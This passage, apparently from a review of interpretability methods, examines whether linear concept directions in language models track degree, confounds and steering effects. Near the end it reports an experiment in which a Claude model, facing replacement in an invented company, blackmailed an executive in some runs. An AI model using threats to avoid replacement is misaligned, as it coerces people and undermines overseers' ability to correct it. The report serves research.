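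Researchers sometimes want to measure share, for example when they ask how much of an annual report deals with governance. But Hazenoot and colleagues had only yes-or-no labels, so they couldn't test whether a sentence that is wholly about pollution scores higher than one that mentions it in passing. They do report one suggestive case, a company's statement that it wants to be economically, socially and environmentally conscious. The experts labelled it as not environmental, but Gemma's concept vectors scored it high even among the environmental sentences. A measure of how much of the sentence concerns the environment should probably have scored it lower.

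### Following a score as a text grows

Researchers can also compute a score after every word to see whether it rises and falls with the concept. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They trained linear probes on pairs of short passages with the same structure. In one ambition pair, Jake confidently announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The ambition set had 11,854 passages, and a language model checked each one's label.

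For each concept, they also made 50 stories with three paragraphs of ten sentences each. A transition sentence joined each pair of adjacent paragraphs, and only these two sentences contained the concept. In an example from layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 when new words implied ambition and fell back below 0.5 when later words did not.

The score fell, following what was happening at that point in the story. It could have stayed high after the first ambitious sentence, because the activation at each word can draw on everything before it. Abdelwahab and colleagues also tried averaging the activations over all the words so far, which responds more slowly as the text gets longer. By the end of the second transition, for example, only 2 of the story's first 22 sentences contain ambition.

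The phrase "waxing and waning" suggests that the concept varies in degree, but the score may rise only because the concept's presence becomes more certain. The words "I aim to" could introduce a modest plan or a grand one, and the ambition becomes clear only at "a million followers". A probe trained to predict whether ambition is present should give a higher probability as evidence accumulates, even if the person's ambition is constant. A test of whether the score tracks degree could use stories in which ambition is unmistakable throughout, but the character's goal grows from passing an exam to running the country.

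### Changing only the dose

If the text stays almost the same, a rise in the score can't be explained by more of the text being about the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied X from safe to dangerous doses. They recorded the model's scores for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm" at the colon before the reply. If the scores track the danger, "afraid" should rise with the dose and "calm" should fall.

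The "afraid" score rose with the dose. The prompt names no emotion and only the number of milligrams changes, so the rise can't come from emotional vocabulary or from a larger share of frightening sentences. The directions also came from stories labelled by emotion, not by its strength. The dose test is therefore better evidence than the mixture test that the score rises with the strength of the emotion.

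A second experiment shows where in the model the difference arises. In two prompts that differ by only one digit, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, with all the pain gone, and asks for help getting more. At that digit, the score for "terrified" shows no clear systematic difference in early layers. The difference appears in later layers, after the model has combined the dose with its context, and is largest at the colon. A larger number alone therefore doesn't seem to raise the score.

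This user expresses no fear at either dose, so the score for "terrified" doesn't measure how frightened the user is. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the higher score on the user's words as the model's assessment of the situation, and the higher score at the colon as preparation for a concerned reply. Raising the dose changes both at once. It also increases the probability of danger along with its severity.

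Comparing doses that are both clearly dangerous, such as 20,000 and 50,000 mg, would reduce the role of certainty. A further rise in the score between them would be hard to explain as growing certainty. But people's alarm might level off too, so the test also needs people to rate how alarming each prompt is. Sofroniew and colleagues relied instead on how a person could be expected to react.

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the dose test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, after rebuilding the emotion vectors from 205,200 new stories. The test tracked the same four emotions across six templates, including one about hours without food, for a total of 24 trends. Of these, 19 had the expected sign, and 20 had an absolute Spearman correlation above 0.7.

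If each sign were an independent coin toss, at least 19 of the 24 would be correct about 0.3% of the time. The trends aren't independent, since a prompt that raises "afraid" will often lower "calm", so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies. Five trends had the wrong sign but only four were weak, so at least one score moved strongly and steadily in the wrong direction. Success with other emotions and situations therefore doesn't guarantee that a score will rise when it should, and anyone using one has to test it on the particular emotion and situation.

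These are rank correlations, so they support a monotonic relation but not necessarily a linear one. The studies also use different units. Hong labels the scores as cosine similarities, but they range from about −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. The scores must be on some other scale, so only the directions and ordering of the trends can be compared with the original.

### When the emotion stops mattering to the next words

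Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that their scores track the emotion relevant to the current context and the upcoming text. In one pair of prompts, a user says their marriage has been either really good or really hard lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the "happy" score stayed somewhat higher in the good version throughout the description of the party. The gap became very pronounced at the colon, where the model has to begin either celebrating with the couple or acknowledging their difficulties, even though the state of the marriage was the same at both points.

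Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, even while the speaker talks about something else. They trained a logistic probe on dialogues to distinguish 15 emotions. On new dialogues from the same set, the probe was right 71% of the time when speakers expressed the emotion naturally and 39% when they discussed a neutral topic without expressing it, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect the probe had learned accidental patterns in the training dialogues.

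The model may still store information about the writer's worry at earlier tokens and can retrieve it through attention when it becomes relevant. A low score in the middle of a message is therefore weak evidence that the writer has stopped worrying. Averaging over the whole message could give a steadier estimate, but a long unrelated question, such as one about the capital of Peru, would then lower the score by reducing the share of the message that expresses worry.

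### Comparing emotion directions with human norms

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation). Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their 171 emotion vectors are arranged along similar dimensions. They computed the principal components of the vectors and, for the 45 emotions that also had human ratings, compared each emotion's position along the components with those ratings. The first component explained 26% of the variation among the vectors and correlated at 0.81 with valence. The second explained 15% and correlated at 0.66 with arousal, with emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "outraged" at one end and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" at the other.

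van der Ben and colleagues repeated the analysis in two open models, with all 171 emotions and nine stories per emotion from each of two story-writing models. The table gives the highest correlations they found at any layer.

| Model under study | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
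| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence replicates well, though choosing the best layer inflates the figures somewhat. Arousal, the closer of the two to intensity, replicates poorly. Even at the best correlation, 0.45, the second component accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the ratings. Gemma's stories gave higher arousal correlations in both models, so a model's advantage on its own stories doesn't fully explain the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal. If stories about terrified and uneasy characters are written in much the same way, the vectors computed from them can't differ much in intensity either.

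Results on human-written text are similar overall. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on activations and treated its accuracy as a distance, so emotions that were harder to tell apart were closer. They then placed the emotions on a two-dimensional map that preserved these distances as well as possible, and rotated and rescaled it to match a map of human valence and arousal ratings for 17 emotions. Judged against 2,000 random shuffles of the labels, the match was significantly better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B.

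Choi and Weber's maps were roughly V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Neutral comments fall in the middle of the direction from unpleasant to pleasant, while strong emotions of both kinds lie further up the arms. Measuring how emotional a text is, regardless of whether the emotion is pleasant, would therefore require the maps' second dimension. The maps also leave out much of the variation among the emotions, which was spread over many more than two dimensions.

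None of these correlations shows whether the score for one emotion rises with its strength. Each emotion contributes a single point, such as its average vector, so the correlations compare "terrified" with "nostalgic", not mild fear with severe fear. Sofroniew and colleagues consider the result unsurprising, because even a simple word-embedding model might give a similar arrangement. Arousal also differs from severity: someone in deep grief may have lower arousal than someone mildly excited about a party. The arousal results suggest that projecting a frightened text's activations onto the line from "uneasy" to "terrified" might measure the strength of the fear, but this would need its own test on texts with graded fear.

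### Directions built from differences in degree

A direction doesn't have to come from a contrast between presence and absence. Before the current work on emotion vectors, researchers studied scalar adjectives, which describe different amounts of the same property, such as "warm" and "scalding". Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, used a method that Garí Soler and Apidianaki had developed in 2020 for BERT, an early language model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting what comes next. It subtracts the activation for the mildest adjective on each scale from the activation for the most extreme one, and averages the differences over N scales:

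d = (1/N) Σ (extreme − mild)

Suppose "warm" and "scalding" have activations (1, 2) and (2, 5), while "likely" and "certain" have (4, 0) and (5, 2). The differences are (1, 3) and (1, 2), so d is their average, (1, 2.5). The method ranks adjectives on a new scale by their cosine similarity with d. If "good" is at (3, 1) and "awesome" is at (3.5, 3), their cosines are 0.65 and 0.89, so the method correctly ranks "awesome" as stronger.

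Lin and colleagues applied this to two sizes each of BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. Their three datasets had 185 scales in total, and human annotators had ordered the adjectives on each scale by intensity. They put all the adjectives on a scale into one input, such as "good great wonderful awesome", and averaged each word's activation over ten random orders so that its position couldn't reveal its rank. They computed d from a different dataset than the one they tested on, leaving out any scales the two had in common.

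They conclude that language models represent a lot of information about scalar adjectives. But the models were worse at predicting when people take a weaker word to rule out a stronger one, which requires using this information. For example, people tend to take "likely" to mean "not certain", but they don't tend to take "good" to mean "not excellent". So a model can contain information about intensity without using it as people do.

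The direction d represents intensity in general, since it comes from temperature, probability and many other scales. Researchers could build a more specific direction by subtracting the average activation of mildly worried messages from that of severely worried ones. Both groups contain worry, so its presence would largely cancel. This severity direction might rank worried messages well by severity but detect worry poorly, so researchers could use an ordinary worry direction alongside it for detection. Like any difference of means, the severity direction would also pick up confounds, such as capital letters or mentions of hospitals.

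### One direction, four tasks

The idea that a longer projection means more of a concept depends on intensity as scaling, one of the two properties in Olah's account of linear representations. In November 2026, Hewitt published two experiments that challenge both properties. The first produced a single steering direction v and four numbers, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v to a model's activations steers it towards one task, adding α₂v steers it towards a second, and so on. One of the tasks is to write responses with negative sentiment. Each multiple of v steers the model towards only its own task, so adding more of v produces a different behaviour instead of a stronger version of the same one.

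The second experiment challenges composition as addition, the idea that adding vectors always combines the features they represent. Hewitt found two vectors that each steer for a different task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task instead of both original tasks.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting each one step by step until it made the desired responses likely, rather than by comparing texts with and without a concept. The training also penalised KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

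The first experiment shows that intensity as scaling can fail for a direction that steers a model. The later layers can respond to different lengths of one direction in completely different ways, so knowing the direction isn't enough to know what a given amount of it will do. The experiment doesn't show that the rule fails for every direction, or how common such failures are among directions found in other ways, because a vector with thousands of adjustable entries can be tuned to satisfy four requirements at once. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, but argues that this isn't reliable enough to build interpretability or safety work on.

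Hewitt sees no reason to consider vectors optimised by gradient descent less natural than differences of means or sparse autoencoder directions. One objection is that the latter come from activations the model produces on real text, whereas gradient descent may find a vector that no text would produce. But averages of activations in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and vectors from gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the output. Hewitt asks critics to define naturalness formally and show that their definition excludes the counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist.

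That demand is fair for steering, where a vector is meant to change the output. For reading, at least a partial criterion is that activations on ordinary text should vary along the vector's direction, and that this variation should correlate with the concept. A difference of means meets part of this criterion by construction, because the activations of two groups of real texts differ along it. A vector trained by gradient descent to change the output doesn't have to meet it. Meeting the criterion doesn't establish that the score rises steadily with the amount of the concept, but researchers can check that on texts with graded labels, without adding anything to the activations.

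### Why steering doesn't settle what a reading shows

Steering tests how later layers respond when researchers add αv to an activation. Reading tests whether activations from severely worried texts have larger projections than those from mildly worried texts. Later layers don't affect these projections, which depend only on the activation and the direction. A direction could therefore rank texts perfectly by worry and still have erratic effects when researchers add large amounts of it.

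Large additions of v also change both an activation's length and its angle to the concept direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* (2026) separates these two effects of steering. Suppose an activation has length 100 and is at right angles to v. The table shows the effect of adding different amounts of v.

| Amount of v added | New length | Angle to v | Share of squared length along v |
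|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90° | 0% |
| 50 | 112 | 63° | 20% |
| 200 | 224 | 27° | 80% |

Most language models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, so adding more of v leaves less of the original activation. Later layers still receive mostly the original activation after an addition of 50, but after an addition of 200 they receive mostly v, with only a weak trace of the text. A change in behaviour between the two may therefore come from losing the original content as much as from having more of v.

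Such additions can also push a score far outside the range found in natural text, and the model's behaviour there is little evidence of whether a score of 8 indicates more worry than a score of 4. If real texts hardly vary along an optimised direction, even a small addition could push the score outside that range.

Hewitt's result also matters to people who only read scores. They can't assume that a score twice as high means twice as much worry, or that it will make the model act twice as worried, just because concepts are supposed to be linear. A more relevant steering test would stay within the range of scores that real texts produce. If mildly and severely worried messages score 4 and 8 on average, researchers could add between 0 and 4 units to the mild ones, then have people who don't know how much was added rate how worried each continuation sounds.

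## Whether the score responds to the intended concept

A score can rise steadily with worry and still partly measure something else. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a small example to show why detection accuracy can't rule this out. Let T be 1 for worried messages and 0 for all others, and let N be 1 for messages about health and 0 for all others. Suppose one readout's score is T and another's is T + 0.5N. The second readout scores worried messages 1 or 1.5 and other messages 0 or 0.5. Both readouts rank every worried message above every other message, so both have an AUROC of 1. But changing the subject from a parcel to a hospital scan raises the second readout's score by 0.5, even if the writer is no more worried.

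The subject is a confound here, meaning a property that varies with the concept in the training texts and that the direction also captures. Length, style and vocabulary are other common confounds. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros examined the errors their self-harm probes made on one collection of posts. The false alarms were mostly mental health advocacy, posts that began with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis, all of which use the vocabulary of self-harm without expressing the writer's own distress. Many of the posts the probes missed used figurative language.

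### Measuring sentence complexity by mistake

Karlekar and colleagues deliberately created a confound when training a direction for grammatical number, meaning whether a subject is singular or plural. Some subjects stood alone, such as "The grandfather", and others had a relative clause, as in "The grandfather that the father visits". In training, 95% of the singular subjects stood alone and 95% of the plural subjects had a relative clause. A direction could therefore be right 95% of the time by detecting the relative clause, with no information about number.

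They then tested each readout on phrases where the link between number and complexity was the same, absent, or reversed. The table gives accuracy at layer 10 of GPT-2, a small older model. V-REx is an existing method that looks for one direction whose loss is similar on simple and complex phrases.

| Readout | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
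| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| V-REx | 93.6% | 58.5% | 22.3% |
| CARE, shared direction only | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| CARE, shared direction and remainder | 99.7% | 92.0% | 85.9% |

A readout with no relevant information would be right about half the time, so one with an accuracy of 6% must depend closely on something. Calling every complex phrase plural would give accuracies of 95%, 50% and 5% in the three tests, almost exactly those of the difference of means. The difference of means also had the same three accuracies in all four combinations of model and layer on this task, as we would expect if it always sorted the phrases by complexity.

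The damage from such a link in the training texts depends on how strongly the confound affects the activations. Suppose a plural subject moves an activation by 2 along one direction, and a relative clause moves it by 5 along another at right angles. The plural training phrases then average 2 and 4.75 along the two directions and the singular ones 0 and 0.25, so the difference of means is (2, 4.5). A plural subject alone, as in "The grandfathers", scores 2 × 2 = 4, while a singular subject with a relative clause, as in "The grandfather that the father visits", scores 5 × 4.5 = 22.5. A cutoff halfway between the two groups' average scores misclassifies both phrases. If the plural subject moved activations by 5 and the clause by 2, they would add 25 and 3.6 to the score, and the same cutoff rule would classify every phrase correctly.

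Complexity probably has a large effect in this experiment because the activations came from the last token, which is a noun in the simple phrase and a verb in the complex one. Logistic regression did slightly better than the difference of means, perhaps because it gives extra weight to texts it misclassifies. Those would mostly be the exceptions to the link, but there were only about 30 among the 600 training phrases. But a trained probe isn't always the better choice against a confound. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds tend to match the type of bird, Fel and colleagues got steadily better results as they moved from a probe towards the difference of means.

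### A shared direction and a remainder for each context

Karlekar and colleagues' own method is called Context-Aided Representation Extraction, or CARE. Each training text needs a label for its context as well as for the concept, and here the contexts are simple and complex phrases. CARE learns one shared direction, w₀, and a vector w_z for each context z. It removes the part of w_z that lies along w₀ and keeps the remainder:

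r_z ∝ w_z − (w_z · w₀) w₀

Both w₀ and r_z have length 1. An activation h from context z then has two logits:

shared: s = w₀ · h + b

combined: c = w₀ · h + r_z · h + b′

The shared logit works for texts whose context is unknown, whereas the combined logit needs the context. Training minimises

λ₁ × loss(c) + λ₂ × loss(r_z · h) + λ₃ × penalty

CARE computes each loss as a log loss within each context, then averages it over contexts. The λ₁ term trains the shared direction and the remainder to predict the label together, and the λ₂ term trains each remainder to predict it alone. The optional penalty pushes the shared direction to work equally well in every context. For the GPT-2 results above, the penalty is the shared logit's loss in its worst context minus its average loss over contexts. Those results used λ₂ = 0, which did best on validation phrases with the same link as in training.

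The shared direction was right 84.5% of the time when the link was reversed. In 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test mix, one of CARE's two logits was significantly more accurate than every other method. CARE's shared direction for harmful requests in Gemma-2B also transferred to 400 prompts from a separate collection, where it was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best other method.

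However, the context labels may not explain why CARE works. Karlekar and colleagues retrained it on the number task after randomly flipping some of these labels. Flipping half of them removes all information about complexity, yet the shared direction in GPT-2 still reached 88.0% with the link reversed, compared with 83.5% when they retrained with correct labels. Something else must account for much of the gain. Unlike ordinary logistic regression, CARE also fixes the length of its directions, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the length.

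CARE still fails in some settings. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B's shared direction had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In training, most harmful requests used role-play or a similar disguise, and most harmless ones were direct. When the test data reversed this pattern, accuracy was 44.5% at layer 10 and 51.5% at layer 15, no better than guessing. For grammatical number in Ministral-3B, the shared logit reached 79.4% accuracy, but the combined logit reached only 6.1%. The remainders apparently encoded which label usually went with each context, so adding them to the shared logit brought the confound back.

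### Two causes of failure

A direction can fail in a new context because of an accidental correlation, as with number and complexity, or because the model encodes the concept differently there. Suppose worry moves activations by (2, 1) in emails and by (2, −1) in chat messages. The shared direction (1, 0) works for both, and the remainders, (0, 1) for emails and (0, −1) for chat, add some accuracy. But if worry moved activations by (0, 2) in emails and (0, −2) in chat, no single direction could work, because any direction that gave worried emails high scores would give worried chat messages low scores.

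Researchers should discard the context-specific part if it reflects an accidental correlation, but keep it if the model encodes the concept differently in different contexts, because it then contains the signal. In the second case, they should also record the context of every text they score. Scores based on different context-specific parts may also need a separate zero and unit for each context.

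To tell the causes apart, Karlekar and colleagues propose swapping the remainders, so that each text uses the one for the wrong context. They tested this with artificial concepts planted in real GPT-2 activations. Swapping changed almost nothing when only the shared direction carried the concept, but it sharply lowered accuracy when the two contexts had conflicting directions. In the conflicting case, the best single-direction method reached 57.7% accuracy, while CARE variants with the correct remainders reached 92 to 96%. On real data, researchers should run the swap on texts where the link between context and label is removed or reversed, because a remainder that had only learned the usual label for its context would look useful on texts like the training ones.

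Researchers can often avoid accidental correlations when they collect the texts. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions, warns that a probe can learn that questions about liver metastases usually get a different grade from questions about parking. It therefore pairs each question with a higher-grade question on the same topic. It also keeps each cluster of topics within only one of the training, validation and test sets.

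### Changing only the confound

A more direct test is to edit a text so that only the confound changes. Klein did this with restaurant reviews, where the concept was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the confound was their opinion of the food. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the training reviews. The measure of sensitivity is

average change in score when only the confound changes / average gap in score between the two classes

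A value of 0 means that the confound has no overall effect on the score, and 1 means that it moves the score as much as changing the concept would. For comparison, Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms.

Among the Qwen2.5-7B readouts that were statistically tied with the best one on AUROC, rewriting only the comments about food moved the "service" score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between the two classes. For readouts that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies, changing the person's gender moved the score by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap. Typical placebo edits moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 across the settings. Detection accuracy did not reliably predict how sensitive a readout was to changes in the other concept, with rank correlations from −0.61 to 0.38 depending on the model and texts.

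The training texts were the main reason the score responded to other concepts. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person is unrelated to whether the review is negative. After Klein selected training reviews in which the two went together, adding or removing a first-person reference moved the sentiment score by a median of 0.12 to 0.17 of the gap. Balancing the training texts removed most of the systematic effects, though less completely for the restaurant reviews. The directions for service and food have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 in these models, so they overlap even when the training texts don't link them.

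Researchers who have labels for the confound can reduce this sensitivity without writing any edits. Klein chose the readout with the highest AUROC on texts where the concept and the confound disagree, such as reviews that praise the service but not the food. The candidates included probes trained after projecting out the confound's direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, choosing this way instead of by ordinary AUROC lowered the sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34 for restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.03 for biographies. Ordinary AUROC fell by only 0.007 for the reviews and 0.002 for the biographies.

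### The pain direction and its matched controls

Some concepts are closely related to many others, so it is hard to edit one without changing the rest. Researchers can instead write control texts that share one property with the concept but lack the concept itself. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) did this for pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They defined pain broadly, to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure as well as injury.

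| Control texts | What a high pain score on them would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fear: a threat without harm | The direction measures danger |
| Negative emotion: mainly anger and disgust | It measures unpleasant feelings in general |
| Bad states of the world, such as taxes | It measures anything negative |
| Painless sensations, such as sunlight on the skin | It measures references to the body |
| Arousal: intense positive experiences | It measures intensity |
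| Sadness: low mood without injury | It measures low mood |
| Numbness: an injury with no pain felt | It measures injury |

Tagliabue and colleagues computed the pain direction as the average activation on pain sentences minus the average on five kinds of control: fear, negative emotion, bad states of the world, painless sensations and neutral statements. They also removed the main components of variation among the controls. On new sentences in natural language, the AUROC for pain against these controls ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across models. The arousal, sadness and numbness texts are a stricter test because they were not used to construct the direction. Pain sentences averaged 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean of the pain and control sentences, while the numbness texts ranged from −0.4 to 0.3. The numbness texts scored above all the other controls in every model, so injury without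 felt pain raises the score, but much less than felt pain does.

It can also be unclear from a direction's name whose state it measures. Tagliabue and colleagues measured the pain score just before the model's reply in 420 short conversations. It averaged 0.43 when the user insulted or otherwise mistreated the model, −0.35 in neutral conversations, and −0.60 when the user was suffering. Of all 21 types of conversation, those about the user's physical pain, such as a migraine or a broken arm, scored lowest, at −1.43. Anyone who used this score to find users in pain would get the ranking backwards. The position probably affects the result, since scores just before a reply tend to reflect the reply more than the user's state.

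Tagliabue and colleagues then checked whether the score was only responding to the word "you", which is common in insults aimed at the model. Praise, compassion and validation addressed to the model averaged −0.03. The rise from the neutral conversations to this average is about two fifths of the rise from mistreatment, so addressing the model as "you" may explain part of the effect. They also rewrote insults so that users insulted themselves, for example changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The averages for three types of insult fell from between 0.25 and 0.70 to between −0.15 and 0.19, although most of the words stayed the same.

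### Overlap between related concepts

Researchers often report a low cosine similarity between two directions as evidence that the concepts are distinct, but the similarity can depend on how the directions are built. Tagliabue and colleagues found that their pain direction had a similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. When they built all the directions by subtracting the same neutral average, these figures rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

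The cosine between pain and fear directions can change with the comparison texts, even when the model's activations stay the same. Suppose activations average (0, 0, 0) on neutral texts, (3, 0, 3) on fear texts and (3, 3, 0) on pain texts, where the first entry represents distress, the second is specific to pain and the third is specific to fear. Subtracting the neutral average from both the pain and fear averages gives directions with a cosine of 9/18 = 0.5. If we instead subtract the average of the fear and neutral texts, (1.5, 0, 1.5), from the pain average, the pain direction becomes (1.5, 3, −1.5), and its cosine with the same fear direction is 0.

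If one concept's texts were among the controls used to find another concept's direction, a low cosine between the two concepts' directions is weak evidence that the model represents them separately. The direction found with those controls may still measure its concept better, because texts expressing the other concept raise its score less. Researchers should report which controls they used as the baseline and also score texts that express only the other concept.

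### How far vocabulary alone can go

Matched controls don't remove every difference in vocabulary. To test how much the remaining differences could explain, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the pain analysis without a language model. It represented each sentence as the average of its words' static vectors, which don't depend on context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Directions computed from these averages separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. Their overlap with fear also changed in the same way when the baseline changed.

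Barenholtz got a similar result with emotion stories from a replication of Sofroniew and colleagues' method, in which the writer had to avoid naming the emotion. Averaged word vectors identified the correct emotion, out of 12, 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Stories about grief share other words even if they never use the word "grief".

Language models still did better on several of the tests. The static direction barely separated pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, while the directions from every language model separated them. Tagliabue and colleagues found that static vectors also failed to reproduce the gap between mistreatment of the model and the user's suffering. Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors can't account for results on prompts that change a quantity but hardly change the wording, such as Sofroniew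 and colleagues' prompts about doses of Tylenol. Results on those prompts are therefore better evidence about the model than high accuracy on stories.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's accuracy could come from the fitting procedure alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffled the training labels but left the activations and test labels unchanged. If a probe trained this way is still accurate on the test set, something is wrong with the procedure or the split. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a typical result on a three-class task. Across 13 models, accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.33, which is chance, with shuffled labels.

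For a random-direction baseline, researchers score the test texts on random directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this ten times at every layer of six models, and AUROC stayed close to 0.5. The spread matters as well as the average, because a random direction is as likely to point away from the concept as toward it. Two directions with AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5, but each separates the groups fairly well. The spread in this study was narrow, so the test texts weren't easy to separate along a random direction.

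Neither baseline detects a confound. Karlekar and colleagues' difference of means would pass both, because shuffling the labels removes their correlation with complexity and with number, and a random direction seldom aligns with either.

Shuffling labels only among similar texts is a stricter test. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probed for categories of words, shuffled labels among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. It also trained a probe on those features alone. If the labels depended only on such features, this shuffling would leave accuracy almost unchanged. The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of n shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 shuffles and 0.01 with 99.

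### When the training pairs are too alike

A direction can work well on new texts of the same kind as its training texts and still fail on the texts that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues tested 576 configurations for measuring whether a program is correct, varying the model, the benchmark, the source of the training pairs, and how they built and read the direction. On BigCodeBench, where the readout has to pick the correct program from four candidates, directions built from the benchmark's own tasks were right 52% of the time on average. Accuracy was 35% for directions built from another set of programming problems and 22% for those built from tasks written by a language model, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On HumanEval, a benchmark of simpler problems, the same changes lowered accuracy less, from 50% to 43% and 42%.

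The controlled pairs, which differ by one small edit, didn't solve the problem. The direction derived from them separated new controlled pairs 83.3% of the time but chose the correct BigCodeBench program only 19.6% of the time. Comparable directions from ordinary pairs chose the correct program 56.7% of the time. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench itself raised the 19.6% to 32.9%, so a poor choice of layer explains part of the gap. The rest may arise because detecting a small edit to a correct program differs from judging a program written from scratch. Matching pairs closely removes confounds, but the resulting direction can capture only the remaining difference instead of the broader concept.

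### A test plan for worry

Suppose a company wants to score how worried customers are from their messages, and the researchers suspect that the readout responds to health topics. They could test this suspicion as follows.

1. Write down what counts. The target is the writer's own worry at the time of writing, so a relative's worry or last year's worry doesn't count.
2. Collect messages in all four combinations of worried or not and health or not, with equal numbers in each. Keep separate sets for fitting, choosing settings and testing.
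3. Compare the readout with simple alternatives: message length, word counts and averaged word vectors. Shuffle the labels 99 times among messages of similar length on the same subject.
4. Score matched controls, such as angry, sad and excited messages, "I'm not worried", and, as in Wilam's work on code, texts that use the word "worried" in another role.
5. Edit about 100 messages in three ways, changing only the subject, only the worry, or only neutral words. Have people check the edits, because language models that reread Klein's accepted negation edits judged that 12 to 22% had also changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or were broken.
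6. Test on real customer messages, including subjects that were absent from the fitting set.

The results might look like this:

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| AUROC over all four groups | 0.95 |
| AUROC for worried messages on other subjects against calm ones about health | 0.80 |
| AUROC of averaged word vectors over all four groups | 0.85 |
| Average gap between worried and unworried messages | 3.0 points |
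| Change when only the worry changes | 2.7 points |
| Change when only the subject changes to health | 0.9 points |
| Change when only neutral words change | 0.1 points |

The readout responds to worry, since changing only the worry moves the score by 90% of the gap. But changing the topic to health moves it by 30% of the gap, far more than the placebo edits do. The researchers should first check whether the fitting texts linked worry with health and, if so, rebalance those texts. If the effect remains, they could project out the direction for health and refit the probe. They would then need to repeat the tests on new messages, because they used the results from the old ones to make the repair. If the readout failed only on some subjects, they could fit a remainder for each subject and swap the remainders.

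How much of this error is acceptable depends on what the score is for. A shift of 0.9 points may have little effect on detection when worried and unworried messages are 3 points apart. But if mildly and severely worried messages differ by only 1.2 points, a mildly worried message about a scan would score almost as high as a severely worried one about a parcel.

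## Comparing the readout with the model's behaviour and its own ratings

Edited and matched texts can show that a score responds to the right content, but not whether the model uses the direction. To test this, researchers steer the model along the direction and observe its behaviour. They also prompt the model for a verdict or rating and compare its answer with the score.

### What steering adds

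If adding a multiple of the worry direction to a model's activations makes its continuations sound more worried, then the later layers respond to that direction. Detection accuracy alone can't show this.

Steering is a weaker test of what else the direction contains. Adding a direction that is 8 parts worry to 3 parts first-person writing would still make the text more worried, and a judge asked only about worry would approve it. Steering also doesn't test the scale of the scores. A readout that uses the projection as its score and one that uses the cube of the projection have the same direction, so they pass the same steering tests, even though two messages that score 2 and 4 on the first would score 8 and 64 on the second.

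The effect of steering on behaviour may not increase steadily with its strength either. Sofroniew and colleagues placed an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented company, where it read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 (a twentieth of the average activation length) raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%. But with the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten him with. Anyone using the blackmail rate to measure anger would wrongly conclude that steering at 0.1 produced less anger than steering at 0.025. Hewitt's single direction that steers towards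 four different tasks is a more extreme case of the same problem.

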